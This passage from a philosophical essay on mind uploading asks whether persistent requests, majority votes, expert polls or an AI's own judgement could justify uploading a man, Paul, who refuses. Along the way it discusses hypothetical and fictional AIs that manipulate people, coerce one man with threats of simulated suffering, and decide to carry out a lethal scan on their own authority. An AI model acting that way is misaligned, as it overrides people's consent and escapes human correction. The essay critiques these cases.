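That would leave him at 22, still firmly opposed. This is only a guess, because the British researchers went back to people once, and nobody knows whether a tenth conversation works as well as the first. Paul has also thought about uploading for years, while many participants had probably given little thought to the statements they rated. He also thinks the scan would kill him, whereas participants risked nothing by agreeing with a policy.

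On the other hand, the models in these experiments had far fewer ways to influence people than Celestia has. They could not close a hospital, study a man for ten years or choose to call on the night after a funeral. A far more capable system could do all of this, and might also find arguments that no present model or human would think of. So the experiments are better evidence of the least such a system could do than of the limits of its influence. They show that AI already has an advantage over skilled people in ordinary conversation, but they are not a basis for estimating Paul's monthly chance of giving in.

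### What developers tell their systems

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document says, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI also commits in the Spec to not letting its models undermine human autonomy.

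Celestia would fail Anthropic's test with Lars, because she probably couldn't tell him about the alcohol and still get his consent. An AI that asked every month could pass, because it could say openly and truthfully, "I will keep asking, because most people agree in the end." Rules against manipulation therefore need a separate limit on repeated requests.

A system may also follow such rules imperfectly. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. Celestia, by contrast, follows her rule exactly, but the rule is bad. Anthropic relies mainly on judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, which leaves fewer loopholes in the wording. But an AI convinced that the survival view is true might judge that wearing Paul down is kind.

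The LessWrong dialogue gives a more extreme case of rule-following. An AI has already copied a man called B without harming him, and now wants to kill the original and use his atoms to improve the copy's life. It may not touch him without his explicit permission. B orders it to stop trying to persuade him, and it obeys. It then mentions a prediction that another AI came into being inside the simulation a second before he gave the order, and that the new AI will create a place where B's copies can suffer unless he agrees to die.

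B can give orders, but he has nobody to enforce them. Anderson, in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that theories of coercion should consider the power to enforce as well as pressure on a person's choices, because that power matters whether or not anyone is under pressure. An AI that ran every scanner and hospital would have this power over Paul even if it never pressured him. His refusal would be safer if people outside its control could switch off the scanners and keep a hospital open. But Celestia talks the programmers who might have built a rival AI into uploading, and an AI could try the same with the people guarding the scanners, so they would need the limits on asking as much as Paul does.

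## Could a majority vote license uploading everyone?

Suppose an AI that isn't allowed to wear Paul down with monthly requests instead holds a referendum on a universal transition, the uploading of every living human whether or not each has agreed. Eighty percent vote yes, and Paul votes no. People routinely obey laws they voted against, so the majority can fairly ask why Paul should be exempt from this one.

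### What the public thinks of uploading

A majority vote to upload everyone would probably fail today. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 and weighted the results to match the census (*Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 2023). They asked whether respondents supported people using future technology to upload their minds into computers, and 59 percent were opposed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The survey's figures for questions of this type leave out respondents who had no opinion, so the 59 percent probably excludes people without a view.

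People may be less hostile when the question is about their own death. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) recruited 128 people online and told them the stories of two fictional uploads, using clips from the series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Afterwards, 38 percent said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said so, and almost twice as many said no. The clips may explain part of the rise, since the 2024 study had no control group. With 128 people, chance could also shift the figure by about eight points either way.

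Only a minority of these participants thought life as an upload would be a direct continuation of their previous self, and only 28 percent would accept surviving as a copy. Yet most thought the new life would be worth living, so a yes vote would not show that the voter believed people survive uploading.

Living for ever is not a popular aim either. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports that 60 percent of 5,153 UK adults did not want to live for ever even if scientists could arrange it, while 19 percent did. Religious belief seems to matter too. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a study of 1,007 people, moral approval of uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered.

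None of these questions was about uploading people against their will. Opinion could also change a lot once people's friends had uploaded and seemed happy, or once a persuasive AI had campaigned. By then, many of the voters might be uploads. On the replacement view, they are new people who may deserve a vote but have no biological brain to lose, while on the death view they are programs that are not conscious. An AI could also produce any majority it wanted by copying one enthusiast several billion times. Somebody would have to decide who is eligible to vote, and it would be hard to do that without taking a side on what uploads are.

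### Would the majority be right?

Supporters of the referendum might claim that a majority is likely to be right about survival, or they might claim that it has authority whether or not it is right. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for the reliability of majorities in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and that the voters err independently of one another. If the number of voters, n, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

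P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k voters out of n. Three voters who are each right 55 percent of the time give

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 57.5 percent.

With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, and with 1,001 it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But the same theorem implies that if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure.

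So the AI would need to know whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. It could not check their accuracy as we check a weather forecaster's, because even a million faithful uploads would not show which voters were right about survival. Each camp also has an explanation for why ordinary people would do worse than chance. Hayworth thinks attention to the passing moment misleads people about what they are, while his opponents can say that an upload's familiar voice makes people think the original person is speaking.

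Independence is an even less plausible assumption. Voters would have read the same few thought experiments, watched the same films and talked to the same AI. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that this shared material points the right way, in which case each voter is right 60 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance that it misleads, in which case each is right 40 percent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 percent of the time, since

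0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55.

But a majority of 101 is now right only about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of eight billion only 75 percent. Adding voters cancels out individual mistakes but not the one they all share. If the AI wrote most of what the voters read, the result of the referendum would largely reflect the AI's opinion. Giving extra votes to people who had studied the subject would not settle the matter either, because the authority of experts also has to be justified.

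Even perfect voters might not be voting on whether people survive uploading, which is the question the theorem is about. Ingrid believes she would survive but votes no because she does not want that life, while one of Thornton's participants might vote yes hoping to leave a contented copy. If Parfit was right that some questions about survival have no answer, there may also be no correct option for the majority to choose.

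### Authority without truth

When a town votes for a bypass, the residents who voted against it still have to pay for it, even if the decision was a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases this duty on equality. People who share a society need common rules but disagree about what they should be. Voting gives each person an equal say, so someone who ignores the result puts his own judgement above everyone else's. This is a serious charge, and Paul cannot answer it by saying he is sure he is right.

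Christiano derives limits on majorities from the same idea. An assembly that strips some citizens of their vote or basic liberties no longer treats them as equals, and so loses its claim to their obedience. If the replacement view is true, universal uploading would take away everything Paul has, including his vote at the next election. A later majority also could not restore Paul's brain, though it could close the town's bypass.

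Mill worried in *On Liberty* about the "tyranny of the majority", and he meant his harm principle to bind voters as well as kings. The US Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in 1943, when it ruled that West Virginia could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag at school. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". If a majority may not make a child salute a flag, it is hard to see how it could have her brain sliced for an upload.

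Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects that people also disagree about which rights there are, and that a vote settles that disagreement more fairly than nine judges do. He may be right about rights whose burdens everyone shares. But most people who vote for universal uploading want it for themselves, so nearly all of the law's burden would fall on people who said no.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), asked what voting rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. If a small group can decide, it may impose heavy losses on everybody else. If nearly everyone has to agree, the bargaining takes for ever and the last holdouts can name their price. A simplified formula shows how these costs trade off. Let k be the share of votes required, L the loss a person risks if anyone at all can decide for them, and D the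 cost of bargaining until everyone agrees. If the expected cost is

L(1 − k)² + Dk²,

it is lowest when k = L/(L + D). When the two costs are equal, a simple majority is best. When L is 99 times D, the best rule requires 99 percent. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights, and losing one's life is about as large an L as there could be. Yudkowsky's abandoned rule, under which a clear 10 percent could block a muddled 60, served a similar purpose.

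Paul's agreement is needed only to upload Paul, so his refusal doesn't prevent the volunteers from being uploaded. The usual complaint about unanimity, that a single stubborn person can stop everyone else, therefore has little force here.

John Rawls argued for a different kind of limit in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion and other deep matters, so when they use state power on fundamental questions, they should be able to justify it with reasons that people with different worldviews could reasonably accept. Wanting to prevent deaths is such a reason, but "the scan will not kill you, because you are a pattern of information" is not. An animalist has no more reason to accept it than an atheist has to accept forced baptism. The same requirement protects Paul's neighbour, because a majority of sceptics could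 not ban voluntary uploading just because they think the upload is somebody else.

### Goods that need everyone

Defenders of collective authority can reply that leaving everyone alone is sometimes impossible. For example, a dam might save a town from floods every spring but drown one farm. If the farmer can veto the dam, he decides for the whole town, which must live with the floods. Requiring unanimity favours the status quo, even though the people who suffer under it never agreed to it.

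The reply works where a benefit depends on everyone. Suppose the AI can power the servers for eight billion uploads only by using land and energy that the refusers need for farming. Some people would then have to give up their plans, and a vote might be the fairest way to decide who. But a government that floods a valley resettles the farmers who live there and pays them for their land. Likewise, the majority could decide how much land and power the refusers keep, as long as it left them enough to live on.

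Most of the benefits of uploading don't require everyone to upload. A volunteer gets her extra centuries whether or not Paul joins her. She can't have his company unless he does, and his daughter may want that very much, but no election has ever given a woman a right to her father's company.

### Compulsory vaccination

States sometimes require people to accept a medical procedure. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts ordered residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that vaccination had made him very ill as a child. A court fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two.

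One part of Justice John Harlan's opinion helps the advocates of a vote. He knew some doctors thought vaccination useless or dangerous, but held that legislators could act on the common belief that it worked, even though science might one day prove that belief wrong. On this reasoning, a legislature may take a side in a scientific dispute.

The rest of the case helps Paul. Harlan upheld the law because an unvaccinated man could infect his neighbours, and refusing to upload carries no such risk. The penalty was a fine, and the law did not let officials vaccinate Jacobson by force. Harlan also wrote that it would be cruel to vaccinate an adult whose health made the procedure seriously dangerous, and he suggested that judges could step in to protect such a person. Paul objects that the scan would kill him, so his case is closer to Harlan's exception than to Jacobson's.

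The later use of *Jacobson* shows the danger of stretching it. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited *Jacobson* and wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting her Fallopian tubes.

### Compulsory moral enhancement

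Some philosophers have proposed altering everyone's brain for the common good. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that technology is making it easier for a few malicious people to kill enormous numbers of others. They thought that if scientists developed a safe way to make people more altruistic and fair-minded, it should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in the water, because those who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. Parker Crutchfield went further in 2019, arguing that if such a programme is compulsory, governments should run it in secret, partly because people who did not know about it would feel less interfered with.

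The philosopher John Harris objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right, and he defended the "freedom to fall". Alexander Zambrano replied to Crutchfield that a secret programme would respect people's autonomy less than an open one, and doubted that the matter belongs to public health. Voters also could not approve a secret programme in any detail, so a majority vote could hardly authorise Crutchfield's version.

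Persson and Savulescu's argument, like Harlan's, depends on the danger that untreated people pose to others. It might apply to a refuser who was plotting to blow up the servers because he thought nobody lived on them. Police could arrest him without uploading him or interfering with refusers who had plotted nothing. In both precedents, the treated person is also, on almost anyone's view, still alive afterwards to complain, vote and sue.

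### Fixing the line between life and death

The laws on brain death are a much closer precedent, because legislators had to decide whether someone was still there. In the 1950s and 1960s, ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working. Doctors and relatives could agree on every physical fact about such a patient and still disagree about whether she was dead. Hospitals needed an answer before they could switch off a ventilator or remove a heart for transplant, and families needed one before they could hold a funeral.

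In 1980, a national body of lawyers who draft model laws for the states developed the Uniform Determination of Death Act with the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission (Bernat 2023, *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*). Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Pope reports in *Brain Death Statutes* that 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have adopted it and that the other 16 have similar rules.

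This shows that majorities can draw a workable legal line through a philosophical dispute, but not that they find the truth. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a Hastings Center commentary, the act relied on the claim that the body soon dies without the brain because the brain holds the body's functions together. When lawyers came to revise the act decades later, it became clear that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

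Although its drafters never considered this consequence, the act, read literally, also classifies everyone who undergoes destructive uploading as dead, because slicing up a brain irreversibly ends all its functions. No believer in uploading would accept that the act settles whether uploaded people survive. If a later legislature votes that they do, Paul is equally entitled to say that its vote doesn't settle the question.

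### New Jersey and Jahi McMath

New Jersey's legislature passed a brain death law in 1991 with a religious exemption. If a doctor has reason to think that declaring death on the basis of the brain would violate the patient's religious beliefs, the doctor must wait until the heart and lungs stop for good. Insurers may not refuse cover because of those beliefs. Orthodox Jews, some of whom hold that a person with a beating heart is alive, were among those who pressed for the exemption. New York has no such exemption but tells hospitals to make reasonable accommodation for religious or moral objections. *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2021) lists religious and family objections among the points on which states differ.

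Jahi McMath's case made the exemption famous. In December 2013, aged thirteen, she had throat surgery for sleep apnoea in Oakland, California. She bled heavily, her heart stopped, and three days after the operation doctors declared her brain-dead. A coroner issued a death certificate. Her mother, a Christian, believed Jahi was alive as long as her heart was beating, and in January 2014 the family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allowed them to treat her as a living patient. Jahi went through puberty on a ventilator. The neurologist Alan Shewmon studied videos of her and concluded that she sometimes responded to requests, though other specialists were unconvinced. She died after internal bleeding in June 2018, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate.

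For four and a half years, Jahi was legally dead in one state and alive in another. This was awkward, but the American legal system coped with it. The exemption was also expensive, since she needed a ventilator and constant nursing, and most neurologists would have said she was already dead. Exempting Paul would cost far less, since he is walking about. He can also explain his objection himself, and nobody disputes that he is alive now.

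There is a more basic reason the precedent doesn't support universal uploading. Declaring Jahi dead allowed a hospital to stop supporting a body whose brain doctors judged to be already dead. Nobody has used a brain death law to justify destroying a working brain on the ground that its owner would live on elsewhere. A New Jersey rule for uploading would also have to be broader than the original, because Paul's objection is philosophical and he may not be religious.

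### Japan's two votes

Japan gave individuals even more say. In 1968 the surgeon Juro Wada carried out the country's first heart transplant, and prosecutors investigated whether he had killed the donor. They brought no charges, but the affair left many people suspicious of brain death. In 1992 a government commission reported that most of its members accepted brain death as death, but a minority did not. Under the law that parliament passed in 1997, doctors could treat a brain-dead patient as dead only if the patient had agreed in writing both to the diagnosis and to donating organs, and the family did not object, so two patients in the same condition could differ in legal status.

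The result was fewer than a hundred brain-dead donors in almost thirteen years, and Japanese children who needed new hearts had to travel abroad. In July 2009 the upper house approved a revision by 138 votes to 82, and most parties let their members vote freely. Since 2010 a family has been able to agree on behalf of a patient who left no instructions, including a child. Anyone can still refuse the diagnosis in advance, and doctors must respect that refusal.

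Parliament thus reduced protection for people with no view and kept it for people who refused. The precedent could justify a majority in doing roughly the same for uploading, but no more, and it is doubtful that it justifies even reducing protection for people with no view. A Japanese family decides about a relative whose brain, according to the doctors, will never work again, whereas most people with no view about uploading are healthy and able to answer.

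### The stalled American reform

Americans have since tried and failed to revise their legal definition of death. A drafting committee of the Uniform Law Commission, as the model-law body is now called, began work in 2021. One problem was that the act requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but the standard tests do not check all of them. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) gives the example of a hormone that some brain-dead patients still release, which is controlled by a region deep in the brain. Another problem was whether to replace "irreversible", meaning that nobody could restore the function, with "permanent", which doctors usually take to mean that it will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it.

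The Uniform Law Commission's draft *Determination of Death Act* (2023) printed two rival definitions side by side. One kept the old wording. The other required permanent coma and the permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* called this a travesty, arguing that a person in a coma is still alive. Most medical organisations wanted the law to match their tests, according to a study of 41 organisations' views described by NYU Langone. The committee stopped work indefinitely in September 2023. Its reasons, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Uniform Determination of Death Act*, included inertia, the political climate and the range of opinion among the groups involved.

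The dispute has moved to the tests. In 2017 Nevada's legislature made clear that doctors there need no consent to test for brain death. In Texas, the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old who nearly drowned in May 2026, sued to stop a Houston hospital from testing her. *Texas family fights for the right to deny brain death testing* (Ma, 2026) reports that state leaders and pro-life groups took their side. Most such lawsuits begin after the diagnosis, Ma explains, but a Texas hospital may withdraw life support once doctors declare a patient brain-dead. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, said he worried about where a right to refuse testing might lead (MDLinx, *A family blocked brain death testing. What happens next?*). Annelise died in August after her breathing tube was removed (KRGV, *Houston area toddler at center of fight over brain death testing*, 2026). Eleven days later, the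 hospital filed a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial (Texas Children's Hospital, *Camp v Texas Childrens*, 2026).

Nearly half a century after the uniform act, Americans still disagree about when life ends, even though doctors can examine the patient. No examination could show whether an uploaded person had survived, so a vote on uploading would probably leave a larger minority unconvinced, and for longer.

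Even if the AI uploaded only volunteers, legislators would still have to settle some matters for everyone. A volunteer's husband needs to know whether he is a widower, her insurer needs to know whether to pay out, and her bank needs to know whether the upload owns her savings. A majority can decide these things without deciding who survives. It could borrow from New Jersey and Japan and let each person's declared beliefs determine their status. Paul's neighbour could then register his belief that he would survive the scan and legally remain the same man afterwards, while the police would investigate a scan of Paul as murder.

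## Could agreement among experts, or an AI's own judgement, license it?

Most voters in the AI's referendum would never have studied personal identity, so if Paul lost, he could still say that they did not know what they were talking about. The AI might instead consult experts on the subject, or rely on its own judgement, which could be better than theirs. Paul already trusts experts with his life when he flies, so he can hardly object to relying on experts in general.

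### What philosophers think

In autumn 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered a questionnaire about their views. One question asked whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation was survival or death. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,016 who answered it, 54.23 percent accepted or leaned towards death and 27.46 percent survival. Nearly all the others rejected the choice or were undecided.

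Opinion was more evenly divided on Parfit's teletransporter, where 40.06 percent of 1,575 philosophers chose death and 35.24 percent chose survival. The teletransporter gives the traveller a new body of flesh and blood, so some philosophers may think a copied body could continue a person's life but a computer could not. In the same survey, 67 percent agreed with Searle that there is no understanding in his Chinese room. The uploading question did not separate the replacement view from the death view, so we don't know how many of the 54 percent held each.

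The most popular theory of personal identity was the psychological one, with 44 percent. Arguments that a person would survive uploading usually rest on that theory, yet far fewer philosophers thought the person would survive. Some who accept the theory may doubt that an upload would be conscious, or may think psychological continuity has to be maintained by a brain.

About a third of the philosophers who chose a side chose survival. If an AI followed the majority, it would upload nobody. If it took one third as the probability of survival and maximised expected years of life, it would upload a healthy woman with 40 years left, because a one-third chance of 1,000 years gives an expected 333 years. The AI cannot determine from the poll which rule to follow, and Paul's life may depend on the choice.

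The philosophers who ran the survey did not offer its results as a guide to the truth, because they thought it unclear whether philosophy converges on the truth. They also found that people who had answered a similar survey in 2009 had mostly kept their views.

### What people in the field think

McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work on preserving bodies and brains to complete a questionnaire, and 22 replied. Asked to imagine the best possible emulation as a way of reviving themselves, 16 of the 22 (73 percent) at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival, five (23 percent) leaned against, and one was unsure.

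McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed. They recruited speakers at a preservation conference and people in their professional networks, who are likely to be optimists and may depend on the field for their income. Several of the paper's authors run or work for preservation organisations. Someone who thought every current route to revival ended in death would have had little reason to join the field.

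People who believe we survive uploading also disagree about what follows. Some think each running copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it would be killing someone. Others think deleting a copy can be acceptable as long as the memories persist. Believing in survival can also make uploading more frightening, because whoever controls the computer would then control you.

McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists, which Marty (2023) describes in *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*. According to the Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists*, Marty surveyed 244 people, mostly from online communities. About half of those who answered said that an upload made by destroying their brain would be them "in the ways that you feel matter". A follower of Parfit could say this without thinking that they would survive. Marty adds that cryonicists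 on each side tend to think the other side is deluded.

In 2017, an earlier survey of 316 cryonicists found that 57 percent thought only their actual brain could be "the real me" (Swan, *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival*). But a nearby question in the survey compared preserving the brain with building a digital replica from photos and emails, so some respondents may have been rejecting that kind of replica, which is far cruder than an upload.

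An AI that wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing which experts to ask. Philosophers would say that uploading is death, preservation practitioners would say that people survive it, and cryonicists would be evenly divided.

### What each expert knows

The newest polls cover larger groups but a narrower question. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?*. The median estimate was a 40 percent chance that a well-preserved brain, together with general data about its species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 percent with recordings from the same brain while it was alive. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists contacted replied, and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists.

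In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), the same researchers asked 334 American doctors to estimate the chance that an ideally preserved brain keeps enough information to make revival possible one day. The median answer was 25.5 percent. The doctors were fairly sympathetic to patients who wanted preservation, and 44 percent would let it begin before the heart stopped if the patient had chosen an assisted death and explicitly asked for this. Their sympathy was for people who had requested the procedure, so it doesn't support scanning Paul.

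Neither survey asked whether the revived person would be the same one. Zeleznikow-Johnston says this of the neuroscientists' survey in a footnote to *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, where he also admits he wants preservation to work. The neuroscientists' questionnaire defined an emulation by its behaviour and internal causal structure. A neuroscientist could in principle test for both, for example by checking whether an uploaded mouse remembers its maze. The upload would pass such a test even if it were, as the replacement view holds, a new mouse with the old one's memories.

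If neuroscientists proved the scan perfect, the AI that put survival at 38 percent would still be only 70 percent sure that the upload is conscious and 60 percent sure that it is the same person. Its estimate would rise only to

0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent.

If someone also proved that the upload was conscious, the estimate would reach 60 percent but go no higher. The median expert in the *Futures with Digital Minds* survey by Caviola and Saad (2025) was 90 percent confident that conscious computers are possible in principle, but a particular upload might not be conscious.

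The remaining 60 percent is a matter for philosophers. They can tell Paul which arguments fail and what each view commits him to, and he should listen to them. But they have no experiment that could show most of their colleagues are wrong, and they don't know better than Paul what he cares about in survival.

### Estlund's question

Suppose the experts all agreed and were right. The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this would still not entitle them to rule. He thought it was a mistake to infer authority from superior knowledge, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietitian may know exactly what Paul should eat without having any right to lock his fridge.

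Estlund also thought that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The polls support him on this disagreement, since Paul would want philosophers on the panel and a believer would want preservation practitioners.

Still, experts do sometimes overrule people who disagree with them. A public health doctor can quarantine a traveller who is sure he is well. Under England's Mental Health Act 1983, an approved professional, often a social worker, can have someone detained in hospital despite their objections if two doctors recommend it, and the reason can be the patient's own health or safety. If doctors may hold a man against his will because they understand his illness better than he does, perhaps experts on identity could overrule Paul.

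But doctors hold this power because Parliament gave it to them and set its limits, not simply because they know more. The patient must have a mental disorder, detention for assessment lasts at most 28 days, and the patient can ask an independent tribunal to end it. Researchers can also check how well psychiatrists predict danger by studying how patients fare after detention. Nobody can check in this way whether experts are right about survival. A parliament could still give experts power over refusers by law, but their authority would then come from the parliament, which would face all the limits on majorities.

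Estlund himself allows some authority without consent. He imagines a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the wounded after a crash. The passenger says he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks refusing would be wrong, and that the passenger is therefore bound as if he had agreed. An advocate of uploading could say that Paul's refusal is wrong too, because he is throwing away centuries of life. But Paul is declining something for himself, whereas the passenger would be abandoning injured people. Even a passenger who has a duty to help still has a say over who may operate on his brain.

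### Checking an AI that knows better

An AI might understand personal identity better than any living philosopher. Estlund's question would apply to it too, but other people would first need a way to tell whether the AI was right.

Mathematicians have largely solved this problem for proofs. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a sound kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the proof is a million lines long and the AI often lies. People still need to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect, and to read the theorem's statement and definitions to check that the AI has proved what they asked for.

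An AI could write arguments about uploading in the same language. A believer in uploading might argue, "Anyone who continues my memories and character in the right way is me. The upload does that, so the upload is me." An animalist might argue, "I am a living organism. The scan ends that organism's life, so the scan ends me." The kernel would accept both arguments because each conclusion follows from its premises. The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false, but the kernel's check doesn't show which.

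Checking would still be useful, because it can expose positions that contradict themselves. Suppose the AI runs two faithful uploads of Helen, A and B, on different servers. If every faithful upload is Helen, then

A = Helen and B = Helen, so A = B.

But A and B are two people, who can meet and argue, so a believer has to give up part of her view. She might say that Helen survives only if the AI runs a single upload. Or she might follow Wiley and Koene in saying that minds branch, so A and B are Helen's descendants and not identical to her. An AI that proved such results could narrow the range of defensible views, but the animalist's view would probably remain.

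A new scientific fact would come closer to a proof. If Kent is right that a science of consciousness might reveal something that ties a person to one successor, the AI could predict the result of an experiment and let human scientists run it. The scientists would not have to trust the AI any more than they trust whoever wrote a proof. But the fact would settle who survives only if people agreed that it was what they had meant by survival.

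An AI's record on other questions would not show that it can judge whether people survive uploading. An AI that had been right about thousands of theorems and medicines would deserve to be taken seriously on most subjects. But people could find its mistakes on those questions, so its developers could train it to make fewer. Nobody could have corrected it in the same way about survival. Its confidence there might come from the books it learned from or the opinions of the people who trained it. Asking five other AI systems would add little if they had learned from the same books.

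It would also not be enough for people to agree after hearing the AI's arguments, since AI can already out-argue skilled human persuaders. One partial test is to have it argue both sides. Suppose it gives 1,000 undecided people its best case that a person survives uploading, gives another 1,000 its best case that the person is replaced, and persuades 600 in each group. Its success with the first group would then be no evidence about whether people survive. If it instead persuaded 600 in the first group and 200 in the second, the case for survival might be stronger, or people might just like hearing that they will live.

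### When the adviser holds the scanner

In most American states, the doctor who declares a patient dead may not help to remove or transplant the organs. This is because a surgeon who needs a heart for one patient, however honest, should not decide whether another patient is dead.

An AI that decided the scan was not death and then carried it out would be breaking the spirit of this rule. It might have its own reasons to want Paul uploaded, since he would need no farmland or hospital and would be easier to look after. Even without such a motive, it would act on any mistake in its reasoning, and nobody would be in a position to stop it. A second AI could review the decision, but if it was a copy of the first, it would probably make the same mistake.

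In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how far people should hand decisions to AI. The dispute began with Mills's (2026) Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, which described a debate about whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society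 should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

Castro reads Amodei as separating two questions, whether machines should govern people and whether they should do more of people's work. Uploading could raise either question. An AI that scans a volunteer is doing a job it was asked to do, however difficult, but it would be governing Paul if it decided that he must be scanned.

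None of the three men was talking about uploading, and keeping humans in charge would not by itself protect Paul. A human government could order the AI to carry out the scan after a democratic vote. Amodei's phrase "self-determination" might rule this out, but only if it applies to each person as well as to a society. A society that voted to upload everyone would be determining its own future, even though Paul would lose control of his.

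### Requiring both

People who distrust experts and people who distrust majorities might both feel safer if the AI needed expert agreement and majority support. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a similar demand. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in".

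Applied to uploading, such a rule would block a universal transition today. Most philosophers who took a side chose death, and most Americans with an opinion opposed even voluntary uploading. It would also guard against some mistakes. Suppose the survival view is false, but there is a 20 percent chance that experts come to agree on it anyway and a 30 percent chance that the public does. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is

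0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent.

In practice, the public would listen to the experts, and both would listen to the AI. If the public followed mistaken experts nine times out of ten, the chance that both were wrong would be 18 percent, so asking the public would add almost nothing.

Even if the two groups reached their conclusions separately, Paul could still object that the scan would end his life and that he has not agreed to it. Expert consensus might give him a reason to reconsider whether he would die, but neither it nor other people's enthusiasm could change the fact that he has not agreed. Consensus would give Ingrid even less reason to reconsider, because she never doubted that she would survive.

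The Statement asks for collective approval because superintelligence would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. Uploading is different because the AI can do it to one person at a time. Medicine already uses collective approval for treatments given to individuals. A regulator's experts must judge a new drug safe and effective before doctors may prescribe it, and elected politicians decide whether public money will pay for it. Once both approve, a doctor may offer the drug to a patient, who may still refuse it.

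Both kinds of agreement could count for more when the person cannot be asked. Suppose Nadia is dying and unconscious after the train crash. If nearly every kind of expert thought she would survive uploading, and nearly everyone who had been asked had chosen it for themselves, the AI would have a much better reason to think that uploading would save her and that she would have wanted it.
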